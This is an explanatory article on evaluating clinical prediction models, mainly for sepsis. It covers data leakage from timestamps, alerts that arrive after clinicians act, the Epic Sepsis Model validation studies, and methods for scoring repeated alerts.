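A developer who backdated the diagnoses would report a score of 0.965, but the model would score 0.642 at the hospital because the diagnosis codes it had learned to depend on would not yet be available. The hospital would have done much better with the model that scored 0.829. The same pattern appeared at 12, 24 and 48 hours.

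Yang and colleagues also tried filtering by event time alone, which includes laboratory results from the moment of the blood draw. This made little difference, but the model's inputs were counts of codes, not test values, so the experiment may understate how much an early result can help. The experiment also included only stays of at least 72 hours, and nobody could have known at hour six whether a stay would last that long.

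A single input can distort a result. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) compares predictions of which COVID-19 patients would need intensive care, made with and without mechanical ventilation as an input. Ventilation usually starts after a patient reaches intensive care. Removing this input lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the PPV from 49% to 17%.

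### Late notes and finished case records

Clinical notes can plainly reveal the outcome. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on the language of intensive care notes, points out that a note about comfort care or bereavement support follows from a decision staff have already made. The paper recommends checking that each note was written before the prediction time, and repeating the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay. Excluding those hours may also remove the most useful warnings.

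The date on a note does not establish that the note was available at the prediction time. *ClinSeekAgent* found two test sets for language models that selected records by the time of the event. In one case, the input included a discharge summary that gave the diagnosis, a flare of Crohn's disease, but was not yet on file at the prediction time. In another, the summary recorded the patient's death and had a chart time of midnight, but it entered the database at 08:19.

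Language models make this problem harder to avoid, because developers can give them an entire case as text and ask what the doctor should have done partway through. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared this approach with revealing the case in stages. In 51.2% of intermediate hospital decisions, models given the complete record explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist. The share ranged from 21.6% for HuatuoGPT-o1-7B to 83.9% for MedGemma-27B, both medical models. Another language model judged whether each decision relied on such results, but a simpler check, which counted citations of items not yet released, gave almost the same figure, 52.8%.

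When the models received the case step by step, their output presented a result as known before it was available in 4.3% of runs. This percentage counts whole runs and the other counts decisions, so the improvement isn't exactly twelvefold, but it is still large. It came from changing what the models could read. Telling them to ignore later results would be a much weaker safeguard than leaving those results out.

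An emergency visit has several natural points at which to cut off the record. Existing tests have used the first 15 minutes after a patient reaches a room and the first 90 minutes after arrival. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) cut off the records of 154,834 MIMIC-IV visits at the decision to admit. They asked language models to list the patient's diagnoses and scored the answers with F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1.

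GPT-5.5, the best general model without extra training, scored 0.40, and a much smaller model the team trained for the task scored 0.51. With only the patient's basic details and main complaint, roughly what front-desk staff know, the trained model scored 0.34. A clinician working from the same written records on a sample of 1,000 visits scored 0.31, largely because doctors list possibilities they want to rule out, while the billing record keeps only the final diagnoses.

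These scores still reflect some data that staff could not yet read. Li and colleagues filtered entries by event time, but staff could typically read laboratory results only 1.2 hours later and radiology reports 1.8 hours later. Li and colleagues therefore describe their inputs as an upper bound on what was available at admission.

Their results also suggest why finished case summaries make a language model look better at diagnosis than it is. Even at admission, the text contained 43% of the diagnoses that the evidence supported, word for word. Models without extra training found 37% to 65% of these, but only 3% to 31% of the diagnoses they had to infer. The clinician found 45% of the stated diagnoses and 48% of the others. A summary written at discharge will usually name the diagnosis, so a model can score well by copying it.

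The diagnoses a model is scored against also need to be chosen carefully. Li and colleagues used a language model to check every recorded diagnosis against the evidence at admission, and 30.4% depended on later information, such as a culture result. Excluding these diagnoses is fair when testing how well a model interprets the evidence available at admission. But it also removed about 34,000 visits that had no other diagnosis to score, and a live system would have to handle those patients too.

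### Checking each field

Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to set the prediction time first, then check whether a live system would have had each input by then. They also want papers to state briefly where each type of data came from and when it became available. The table applies their advice, and that of Albu and colleagues, to common data fields.

| Field | What the stored time may mean | What to do in the test |
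|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | When staff took the sample | Use the time the result was posted; if there is none, add a realistic delay for that test |
| Vital signs and nursing observations | An estimate, or the planned hour | Use the time of entry; if there is none, assume the end of the shift |
| Clinical note or discharge summary | The date of the events it describes | Use the time it entered the record; otherwise leave it out |
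| Drug infusion | The start | Withhold the total amount and duration until it ends |
| Drug order with a date but no time | Any moment that day | Assume the end of the day |
| Diagnosis codes for this stay | Often no time at all | Leave them out; use earlier stays or a problem list with entry times |
| Length of stay | Known only at discharge | Use the hours since admission instead |
| Any field missing from the live feed | Irrelevant | Leave it out, or add it to the feed first |

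Developers then need to check that their code follows these rules. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can detect leakage, so someone has to think through the order of events. Albu and colleagues are a little more hopeful and suggest looking at which inputs matter most to a trial model. If a history of bloodstream infection is the best predictor of a current one, the "history" probably includes the current stay.

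They also propose a direct test. The developer processes a complete stay in one go and saves the inputs for each prediction time, then processes the same stay again in steps, adding only the data up to each prediction. If the two sets of inputs differ, data from later in the stay has reached an earlier prediction, perhaps through a time-zone error or a faulty link between tables. The test relies on the stored times. If every form in the archive has the time 14:00, both runs will contain the same error and their inputs will still match. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends freezing the information that was visible at each prediction. A hospital that does this with a live model doesn't have to reconstruct that information later.

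## Predictions that arrive after the clinician has acted

Limiting a model to the data available at each prediction time excludes laboratory results that nobody could yet read, but not the orders for those tests. Unlike a diagnosis code added after discharge, a blood culture order is on record in time for the prediction, but only because somebody already suspects a serious infection. Mr. Hale's 01:00 score could legitimately use the orders the night doctor had placed two minutes earlier, but much of the score's rise came from what the doctor already suspected.

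Models can predict a great deal from what staff do. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), cited by Yang, Jiao and colleagues, covered about 42.9 million hospitalizations. Its models used only administrative data and records of the care team's actions, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, yet performed nearly as well as published models that had the full record.

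### When staff begin to suspect

Clinical recognition is the point at which staff begin to suspect the condition. No database records that moment, so researchers use a stand-in, usually the first order that suggests suspicion. A written note of concern is the most direct evidence, but doctors write notes late and sometimes not at all. Test orders have clear timestamps, but some hospitals order lactate tests under a screening rule for patients nobody is worried about. Treatment is stronger evidence of suspicion, but it comes later.

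In Mr. Hale's case, the first order suggesting that staff suspected a problem came at 00:58, nearly two hours after the 23:00 alert. But the nurse who charted a pulse of 112 and falling blood pressure at 22:40 was probably already worried. A test that uses the order time as the time of recognition would show the alert coming before the staff's recognition, when it may not have. Leaving orders out of the model's inputs wouldn't fully solve this, because a worried nurse also takes vital signs more often.

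A screening rule causes the opposite error. If every feverish patient gets a lactate test on arrival, an evaluation that stops at the first lactate order excludes predictions that could still have given staff new information. Yang, Jiao and colleagues recommend choosing the stand-in before the analysis, repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives, and stating how it handles routine orders and patients with no qualifying order.

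### The Epic sepsis model before the first order

The best-known test of this kind concerns a model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression that produces a score from 0 to 100, and its inputs include antibiotics.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The study found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged developed the condition. The scores often crossed the threshold only after staff had measured lactate or given antibiotics.

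Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, based a test on that last observation. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The model had scored each patient every 20 minutes. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that clinicians had recognized sepsis.

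| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it doesn't measure early warning. The 0.62 excludes those scores but still includes ones from after staff had acted. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. When only scores from before those orders were counted, the model ranked patients no better than chance and flagged one in five of those who developed sepsis.

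Kamran and colleagues also tried each order separately. Stopping at the blood culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, the largest drop for any single order. They suggest that clinicians order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, which makes the order very informative. Stopping at the fluid order lowered the AUROC only to 0.61. That cut removes little, because fewer than 30% of the patients with sepsis had a fluid order, and the median order came four minutes after they met the criteria.

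### What else changes at the earlier cut-off

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), a news article on the study, interprets the drop as a sign that the model was picking up on tests and treatments. But stopping at the first order would probably make any model do worse. It also removes hours of data, and it leaves the model very little time with the patients whose sepsis was most obvious, since staff act on those soonest.

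Kamran and colleagues found that the typical patient with sepsis had 79 laboratory and medication orders on file when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign that clinicians had recognized the condition. So they divided these patients into five groups by the amount of data available. The model did worse before recognition in all five groups, though the gap was smaller in groups with more data.

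They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. If any model would lose 0.09 from seeing less of the stay, the remaining drop of about 0.06 in the Epic model's AUROC might come from its use of clinicians' actions. This estimate is rough because the two models could lose accuracy for other reasons too.

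The test probably also lowered both models' results by comparing shortened records from patients with sepsis to full records from everyone else. The published percentages imply roughly 15,600 false positives with all scores included, 16,500 with only the scores from before the sepsis criteria were met, and 14,300 with only those from before the first order. Rounding could explain the differences, which suggests that the cut-off never shortened the records of patients without sepsis. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, after about 15 scores. The median stay for everyone else was 86 hours, or about 258 scores. The highest of 258 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 15 even when the patients are equally ill, which may explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5.

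The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is therefore a poor measure of how much the model depended on doctors' suspicions. Yang, Jiao and colleagues make the general point that stopping at a sign that doctors have recognized the condition changes the mix of patients and how common the outcome is, so the difference between two results can't be attributed to clinical judgment alone.

The objection is much weaker for a hospital that wants early warning, because a warning would be useful before the first order, when staff also have little data. The sensitivity of 20% also doesn't depend on how the test handled patients without sepsis. It means that 80% of patients with sepsis had no alert before staff began to act.

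*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* distinguishes the easy cases from the patients an early warning is supposed to help. It tests its models separately on patients with sepsis for whom nobody had ordered a sepsis screen or blood culture within 30 minutes of triage (the first assessment on arrival). It also reports the share of sepsis cases that the models flagged before staff ordered antibiotics, counting patients who got no such order in the first 12 hours.

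### The current version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organizations were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 were still using the original. Kamran's results therefore apply to a model still in wide use.

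Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 emergency and inpatient visits at four health systems. They defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both suspected infection and failing organs. Then, if an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture came before the Sepsis-3 time, they moved the cut-off back to the first such order.

| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before the first order | Median time from correct alert to recognition |
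|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

These results are much better than Kamran's, so 0.47 shouldn't be taken as the current product's performance. But the two studies differed in more than the model. The original version, which ran in the background on the same visits as version 2, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, compared with 0.62 in Kamran's test. The newer study included many short emergency visits, which give a patient without sepsis little time to reach a high score. Version 2 still outperformed the original at every site.

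The newer figures have limitations. Clinicians could see version 2's alerts, so an alert may have prompted the order that the study used to date clinicians' recognition of sepsis. The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count result, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. This exclusion removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the PPV was between 13% and 26%, so most flagged patients did not develop sepsis.

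Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem of visible alerts by running version 2 on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. They repeated Kamran's test with three definitions of sepsis and concluded that accuracy did not fall significantly before recognition.

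That result follows partly from the definitions of sepsis onset. In this study, Sepsis-3 onset was the time of the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. The main test therefore already stopped at about that point, and removing scores from after the culture or antibiotic order changed almost nothing. The definition Medicare uses to grade hospitals dates onset from vital signs and organ failure instead, and with that definition, removing those scores lowered the AUROC slightly.

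The results were different for lactate orders. Stopping at the first one lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised a measure that summarizes PPV across all thresholds from 0.24 to 0.38. Worse model performance alone would not explain both changes. The most likely explanation is that sepsis was more common in the remaining sample, in which case neither change measures the effect of losing the lactate order.

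Sepsis-3 is also limited as a test of early warning because it counts patients as having sepsis only if staff eventually took a culture and gave antibiotics. If staff never noticed a patient's sepsis, an alert for that patient would count as a false positive.

### Early compared with what

Developers usually describe how early an alert comes by its lead time, the interval between the alert and some later event. The choice of event can affect lead time more than the choice of model does. Mr. Hale's 23:00 alert came five and a half hours before he went to intensive care but less than two hours before the doctor's orders.

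Dutta and colleagues' results show the same thing on a large scale. At the threshold of 9, which best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, the median lead time was 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3, 4.5 hours under the Medicare definition, and 1.4 hours under the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis nationally. The three definitions select somewhat different patients as well as different onset times, so lead times from different studies can't be compared without checking both.

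None of these definitions marks when a doctor would want to treat. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres to read case histories based on eight real patients with sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

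A model that correctly predicts Sepsis-3 onset four hours ahead gives an early warning by every standard measure, but the warning comes three hours after the average clinician in the survey would have begun treatment. The median lead was under four hours at Mass General Brigham and two hours at Tufts Medicine in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Lead times varied widely, though, and a quarter of the correct alerts at Mass General Brigham came more than 22 hours before onset.

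The seven-hour gap may overstate the gap on a ward, because all eight patients in the survey had sepsis and the clinicians had nothing else competing for their attention. In Kamran's hospital data, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, although a quarter came more than 11 hours before. That study used a different definition of sepsis, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but in both, clinicians tended to act before the patient met the criteria. Better modelling of Sepsis-3 onset can't fix this, because treatment should often have started by then. Weissman and colleagues want developers to predict outcomes that line up with bedside decisions.

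### Testing whether an alert came first

An alert that comes before the first order could still be a lucky guess or reflect only the patient's general frailty. Yang, Jiao and colleagues propose a stricter, three-part test for any claim that a model detected a change before the staff did.

- Clinicians, or rules that someone has checked against clinical judgment, decide when the change first became recognizable. They see only what was on file at each moment, and don't know the model's score or what happened to the patient. Patients who later deteriorated are mixed with patients who didn't.
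- The researchers compare the model's output with those judgments, and count false alerts per day of patient care.
- For each patient whom staff later recognized as deteriorating, they check whether the first alert fell after the change became recognizable and before the chosen sign of recognition.

Suppose reviewers look at Mr. Hale's record every 15 minutes. At 22:30 they see nothing unusual. At 22:45, with the nurse's new readings on file, they judge that he has departed from a normal recovery. The 23:00 alert falls between that judgment and the 00:58 orders, so it counts as detecting the change first, 1 hour and 58 minutes before the orders. With a lower threshold, the model might have alerted at 14:00, when his score reached 0.07. The proposal would class that alert as a prediction of later trouble, because there was no change yet to detect. An alert between 22:30 and 22:45 would stay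 unclassified.

Even this careful timing is suspect in Mr. Hale's case, because the alert went to the doctor's phone and may be why the doctor came. Yang, Jiao and colleagues therefore want the model to run without clinicians seeing its output. The reviewing would also take a lot of expert time. They describe the method but do not test it on patients in their paper.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did something close to the first part in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*. Their system, ICUGuardian, uses several cooperating language models to reassess an intensive care patient every hour and warn when the patient may soon need treatment, such as a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure. They ran it on 100 past stays, releasing the records hour by hour.

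Three intensive care physicians then reviewed 46 pairs of times, each consisting of an alert and the actual start of the treatment, without knowing which was which. They saw the record up to each time, with the treatment hidden, and rated how appropriate a warning would have been. Of 138 ratings of alert times, 82.6% were 3 or higher on a five-point scale. The median alert came 4.84 hours before treatment, and alert times scored slightly higher on average than treatment starts, 3.70 against 3.49. The five alerts that came more than 12 hours ahead averaged only 2.73.

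This is better evidence than a lead time alone, because it shows that the record often contained good grounds for a warning hours before treatment. But the choice of pairs limits how far it applies to alerts in general. Yang, Qiu and colleagues started from treatments that patients received and looked for an alert to match each one. ICUGuardian issued 271 treatment alerts, and for 128 of them the patient never received that treatment during the stay. The physicians' timing review included none of those 128. The alert and treatment in a pair also had to be more than an hour apart, which excluded alerts just before treatment and lengthened the median lead time.

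The start of treatment also doesn't show when the staff noticed a problem. A team may watch a patient's blood pressure fall for three hours and try fluids before starting a stronger drug. The physicians would consider an alert during those hours well timed, even though the team already knew about the problem. Two of the three databases also listed laboratory results under the time of the blood draw, so some alerts may have used results before anyone could read them.

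### What a late alert can still do

Defenders of existing models can reply that an alert can be useful even if it surprises no one. A doctor who has ordered a lactate test may not have ordered antibiotics, and antibiotics that have been ordered may not have been given. If Mr. Hale's antibiotics were still in the pharmacy at 02:00, an alert to the nurse could get them to him sooner.

That is plausible, but accuracy figures can't support it. The relevant measurement is the time to treatment with and without the alert. Kamran and colleagues cite Burgin and colleagues, who found no improvement in time to antibiotics with the original Epic model. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis More Quickly* compares a hospital's own alert in two groups of patients. In the group where the alert came before the antibiotics, it fired after a median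 of 0.2 hours, compared with 3.7 hours in the other group. Yet the first group received antibiotics 0.9 hours later than the other group.

This doesn't show that the alert delayed treatment, because patients whose antibiotics come late have more time to trigger an alert beforehand. They would be more likely to end up in the "alert first" group even if the alert had no effect. A fair comparison needs similar patients with and without the alert, chosen without regard to when they were treated.

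The case for using late scores to set priorities is stronger. A doctor who suspects sepsis in six patients may want to know which of them can safely wait for more tests before treatment. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* used two models to sort 34,087 patients by their chance of having sepsis and of going into shock. About 40% were classed as having only possible sepsis. Very few of them developed it, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to their outcome. A score that identifies such patients could spare some of them hurried treatment, even after someone has suspected an infection.

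Some tools are designed for use after doctors already suspect an infection. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (2026) tests one that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorized for such patients. All 6,027 adults in the study had a suspected infection, and the study compared the tool with the blood markers and clinical scores that doctors might otherwise use.

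A hospital that wants to use the Epic model in this way needs the same kind of test, starting when staff first suspect sepsis and including only the patients they suspect of having it. Kamran's 0.87 can't replace that test because it comes largely from distinguishing patients whom staff were already treating for sepsis from the tens of thousands who never had it. A doctor choosing among six suspected cases must make a much harder comparison.

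## Scoring a model that runs again and again

Both versions of the Epic sepsis model can score a patient every 15 minutes, or 288 times over a three-day stay. The test that found an AUROC of 0.87 for the original version used only the highest score from each stay. Other researchers pick a different score or use them all, and the same model can look excellent or mediocre depending on that choice.

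### From many scores to one figure

Do and colleagues compare three common methods. A patient's score at hour t is s(t), computed from only the data up to that hour. T is the hour when sepsis begins or, for a patient who never develops it, the hour when the record ends. The prediction horizon is h.

- Fixed-horizon evaluation uses one score per patient, s(T − h). The correct answer is "yes" if the patient developed sepsis and "no" otherwise.
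- Peak-score evaluation also uses one score per patient, the maximum of s(t) over all hours before T, with the same correct answer.
- Continuous evaluation uses every s(t) before T. The correct answer is "yes" if the patient developed sepsis and T − t ≤ h. It is "no" for all other scores, including the early scores of patients who later developed sepsis.

Suppose a model runs every three hours, with a threshold of 0.30 and a horizon of six hours. Consider two invented patients: Mrs. Lind, who develops sepsis at hour 15, and Mr. Osei, who goes home at hour 30 without developing it.

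| Hour | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs. Lind | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.40 | Sepsis | | | | |
| Mr. Osei | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Fixed-horizon evaluation compares Mrs. Lind's score at hour 9 (0.22) with Mr. Osei's at hour 24 (0.12). Peak-score evaluation compares her highest score (0.40) with his (0.45). Continuous evaluation counts her scores at hours 9 and 12 as positives and the other 11 scores as negatives. Pairing each positive with each negative gives 22 pairs, and the positive score is higher in 16 of them.

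| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | AUROC if Mr. Osei's record stops at hour 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | 1.00 | 0% | No alerts | 0.00 |
| Peak score | 0.00 | 100% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Continuous | 0.73 | 50% | 25% | 0.75 |

With one score from each of two patients, the AUROC can only be 0 or 1, so the example exaggerates the differences. The last column uses absolute matching, which Do and colleagues call onset matching.

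Researchers can use fixed-horizon evaluation to study how early a model detects sepsis, but a ward can't run a model that way because the scoring time, T − h, depends on when sepsis begins. Peak-score evaluation shows whether a patient would ever have set off an alert before sepsis began. In continuous evaluation, the PPV is the chance that sepsis will follow within h hours of an alert, which is what the doctor who receives the alert needs to know.

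### One network in Boston and Berlin

Do and colleagues applied all three methods to a temporal convolutional network, a neural network that looks for patterns in sequences. They had trained it on MIMIC-IV to estimate every hour the chance that sepsis would begin within the next six hours. They then ran it, without retraining, on 40,132 stays in eight Berlin intensive care units, 4,134 of which (10.3%) involved sepsis.

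With continuous evaluation, the AUROC was 0.84 on MIMIC-IV test data and 0.67 in Berlin. Fixed-horizon evaluation gave 0.61 in Berlin, while peak-score evaluation gave about the same result as continuous evaluation. Part of the difference between the datasets may come from the definition of sepsis. The Berlin data had no microbiology results, so the team inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

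The evaluation method could also change which model performed better. The network beat a logistic regression in every main comparison except fixed-horizon evaluation in Berlin with unmatched controls, where the logistic regression did better.

Onset matching lowered the continuous AUROC on MIMIC-IV by 0.06, less than half the drop it caused in the fixed-horizon result. But it raised the peak-score AUROC by 0.04 on MIMIC-IV and 0.08 in Berlin. Without matching, longer stays are more likely to contain a high score by chance, as in Kamran's test. If each hourly score of a healthy patient independently has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of at least one crossing is 22% over 12 hours (1 − 0.98^12) and 77% over three days (1 − 0.98^72). In practice, consecutive scores tend to be similar, so the true increase is smaller.

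For sepsis patients, only scores up to onset count, and onset can come early in a long stay. That may be why matching raised the peak-score result even in Berlin, where sepsis patients stayed longer overall. When Do and colleagues took the peak only from the last few hours before onset and excluded patients whose stays were shorter than that window, matching generally lowered the AUROC on MIMIC-IV instead.

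They also varied the horizon, and on MIMIC-IV the continuous AUROC rose to 0.87 at one hour. As a check, they tried horizons of up to 100 hours, since a model that detects sepsis itself should do poorly so far ahead. The AUROC fell towards chance in Berlin but stayed well above chance on MIMIC-IV. The network may have learned to recognize generally sick patients or the habits of the hospital where it was trained.

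Do and colleagues prefer continuous evaluation without matching because a ward monitors patients until they leave. Wards do work this way, but evaluation without matching includes the hours before discharge, when prediction is easy. On MIMIC-IV, matching lowered the score by 0.06, which roughly indicates how much those hours had raised it.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares two ways of evaluating version 2 of the Epic model on the same 31,951 hospitalizations. The patient-level test used peak scores. Every hour, the prediction-level test took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

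| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The peak-score method favoured the model here. The median patient without sepsis stayed only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alert. The patient-level test also ignored alerts for sepsis patients that came more than eight hours before onset.

The 0.62 is an average of separate AUROCs for each hour since admission, so giving higher scores early in the stay, when most sepsis began, did not raise it. This may be one reason it is lower than the prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found with a four-hour horizon when they tested the same model at four health systems. Those health systems had also tuned the model to their own patients, which the Tufts hospitals had not done.

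The PPV fell sharply in both studies. At the thresholds Wong and colleagues used, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only 2% to 4% of the individual scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis. The second range applies to a hospital that never silences repeat alerts, because every 15-minute score above the threshold counts as a separate alert.

Counting by patient can also understate the difference between two systems. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, tested P-WIN, a model that predicts events such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. They compared it with the unit's existing rule-based tool at a threshold where both caught 38% of events. The old tool flagged 9.4 admissions for each correct one, about 1.6 times P-WIN's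 6.0. It raised 0.10 alerts per patient-day, about three times P-WIN's 0.03. The difference in alerts is larger because the count by admission leaves out repeated false alerts.

### Silencing repeated alerts

Most live systems suppress further alerts about a patient for some time after the first. Do and colleagues simulated this by silencing further alerts for four hours. They used a threshold that gave 80% sensitivity in continuous evaluation before silencing.

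| Alarms per patient-hour | No silencing | Four-hour silence |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, sepsis | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| MIMIC-IV, no sepsis | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Berlin, sepsis | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Berlin, no sepsis | 0.55 | 0.14 |

In a full 12-bed unit where nobody develops sepsis, staff would receive about 20 false alarms in a 12-hour shift at the silenced Berlin rate (0.14 × 12 beds × 12 hours), compared with about 79 without silencing. Silencing reduced the number of alarms but didn't make each one more informative. In Berlin, patients with sepsis set off alarms about 1.3 times as often as other patients, with or without silencing.

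The length of the silence after an alert varies widely. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) uses 30 minutes. *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* uses 48 hours, on the assumption that staff act on the first alert.

Muting alerts for a long time can make a model look much worse. In the Tufts data, muting them for eight hours lowered the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. According to the study, this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early alert that counts as false, and the muting then blocks a later alert closer to onset.

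Mrs. Lind's alert at hour 6 would likewise mute the one at hour 12. The first alert came nine hours before sepsis, outside the six-hour horizon, so the test would record a false alert and a missed case. On a ward, though, someone might have examined her at hour 6 and watched her more closely from then on. The 0.53 doesn't show whether staff would have learned anything new from the muted alerts.

*Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) proposes a scoring rule that allows for this. The rule gives full credit for the first correct alert for an event and penalizes each repeat a fifth as much as a false alarm. In a worked example with two events, silencing lowered ordinary sensitivity from 67% to 33% because it removed correct repeats. Under the proposed rule, sensitivity stayed at 100%, while precision (equivalent to PPV) rose from 31% to 67%.

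### Scoring by event

A simpler solution is to count events when measuring sensitivity and alerts when measuring PPV. The 2019 circulatory failure study did this for a warning system with an eight-hour horizon. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) calls the two measures event recall and alarm precision:

Event recall = events with at least one alert in the preceding h hours / all events

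Alarm precision = alerts with an event in the following h hours / all alerts

An alert came three hours before Mrs. Lind's sepsis, so event recall in the example is 100%. Continuous evaluation gave a sensitivity of 50% because it also counted the lack of an alert at hour 9 as a miss. Alarm precision is 25% because only one of the four alerts came within six hours of sepsis. Changing the threshold gives other pairs of recall and precision, which researchers can plot as a curve.

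Event recall alone doesn't show whether an alert came early enough to help. *The prophet’s rite of passage* gives the example of a system that calls an ambulance 20 seconds before a cardiac arrest, which is correct but too late. Researchers can also report the lead time. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* includes timing in its definition of sensitivity, counting an alert only if it falls within the horizon and leaves a minimum time to intervene.

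An alert that never switches off can also inflate event recall, because it catches every event. Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, prevents this by matching each new alert to at most one episode of low blood pressure during surgery. An alert that stays on gets no credit for later episodes until it has switched off and on again.

Under this rule, one of Zhao's models caught 10.9% of episodes when a single high score set off an alert, and 16.3% when an alert required two in a row. Alarm precision rose from 8.2% to 14.0%. Each version's threshold was chosen on separate validation data to allow at most 0.25 false alerts an hour. On the test data, the two-score version produced 0.23 an hour and the single-score version 0.15, so some of the two-score version's higher recall came from using more of the allowance.

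### An alert changes what follows

All these methods treat the rest of a stay as if nobody had responded to the alert. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) argue that accuracy figures for models that trigger alerts therefore don't show how many bad outcomes the alerts would prevent.

"Testing clinical prediction models on the schedule clinicians can follow" starts with a model that runs once, such as a sepsis score at birth. If the model correctly flags 100 babies who would develop sepsis, and treatment multiplies each baby's risk by ρ, the alerts prevent 100 × (1 − ρ) cases, or 50 if ρ is 0.5. Even a perfect treatment can't prevent more than 100 cases, so the number of true positives is an upper limit on the number of cases prevented. If ρ is the same for every baby, a model with 100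 true positives prevents more cases than one with 80, for any ρ below 1. This comparison fails if one model mainly finds babies who are too sick to benefit and the other finds those who would respond.

Repeated predictions add another difficulty, because continuous evaluation counts the hours in an old record after the first alert, even though a response to that alert might have changed the patient's course. Suppose a 23:00 alert leads a nurse to call a doctor, who gives fluids, and the patient's blood pressure recovers. The midnight score would then be lower than the one in the old record, and the later alerts might never happen.

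Schuler and colleagues recommend keeping only each patient's first alert and counting any later outcome as one the alert might have prevented. Until that alert, the patient's course is the same with or without the model, so old records give a fair estimate of how many patients will trigger an alert. The number of true positives is again an upper limit on the outcomes prevented.

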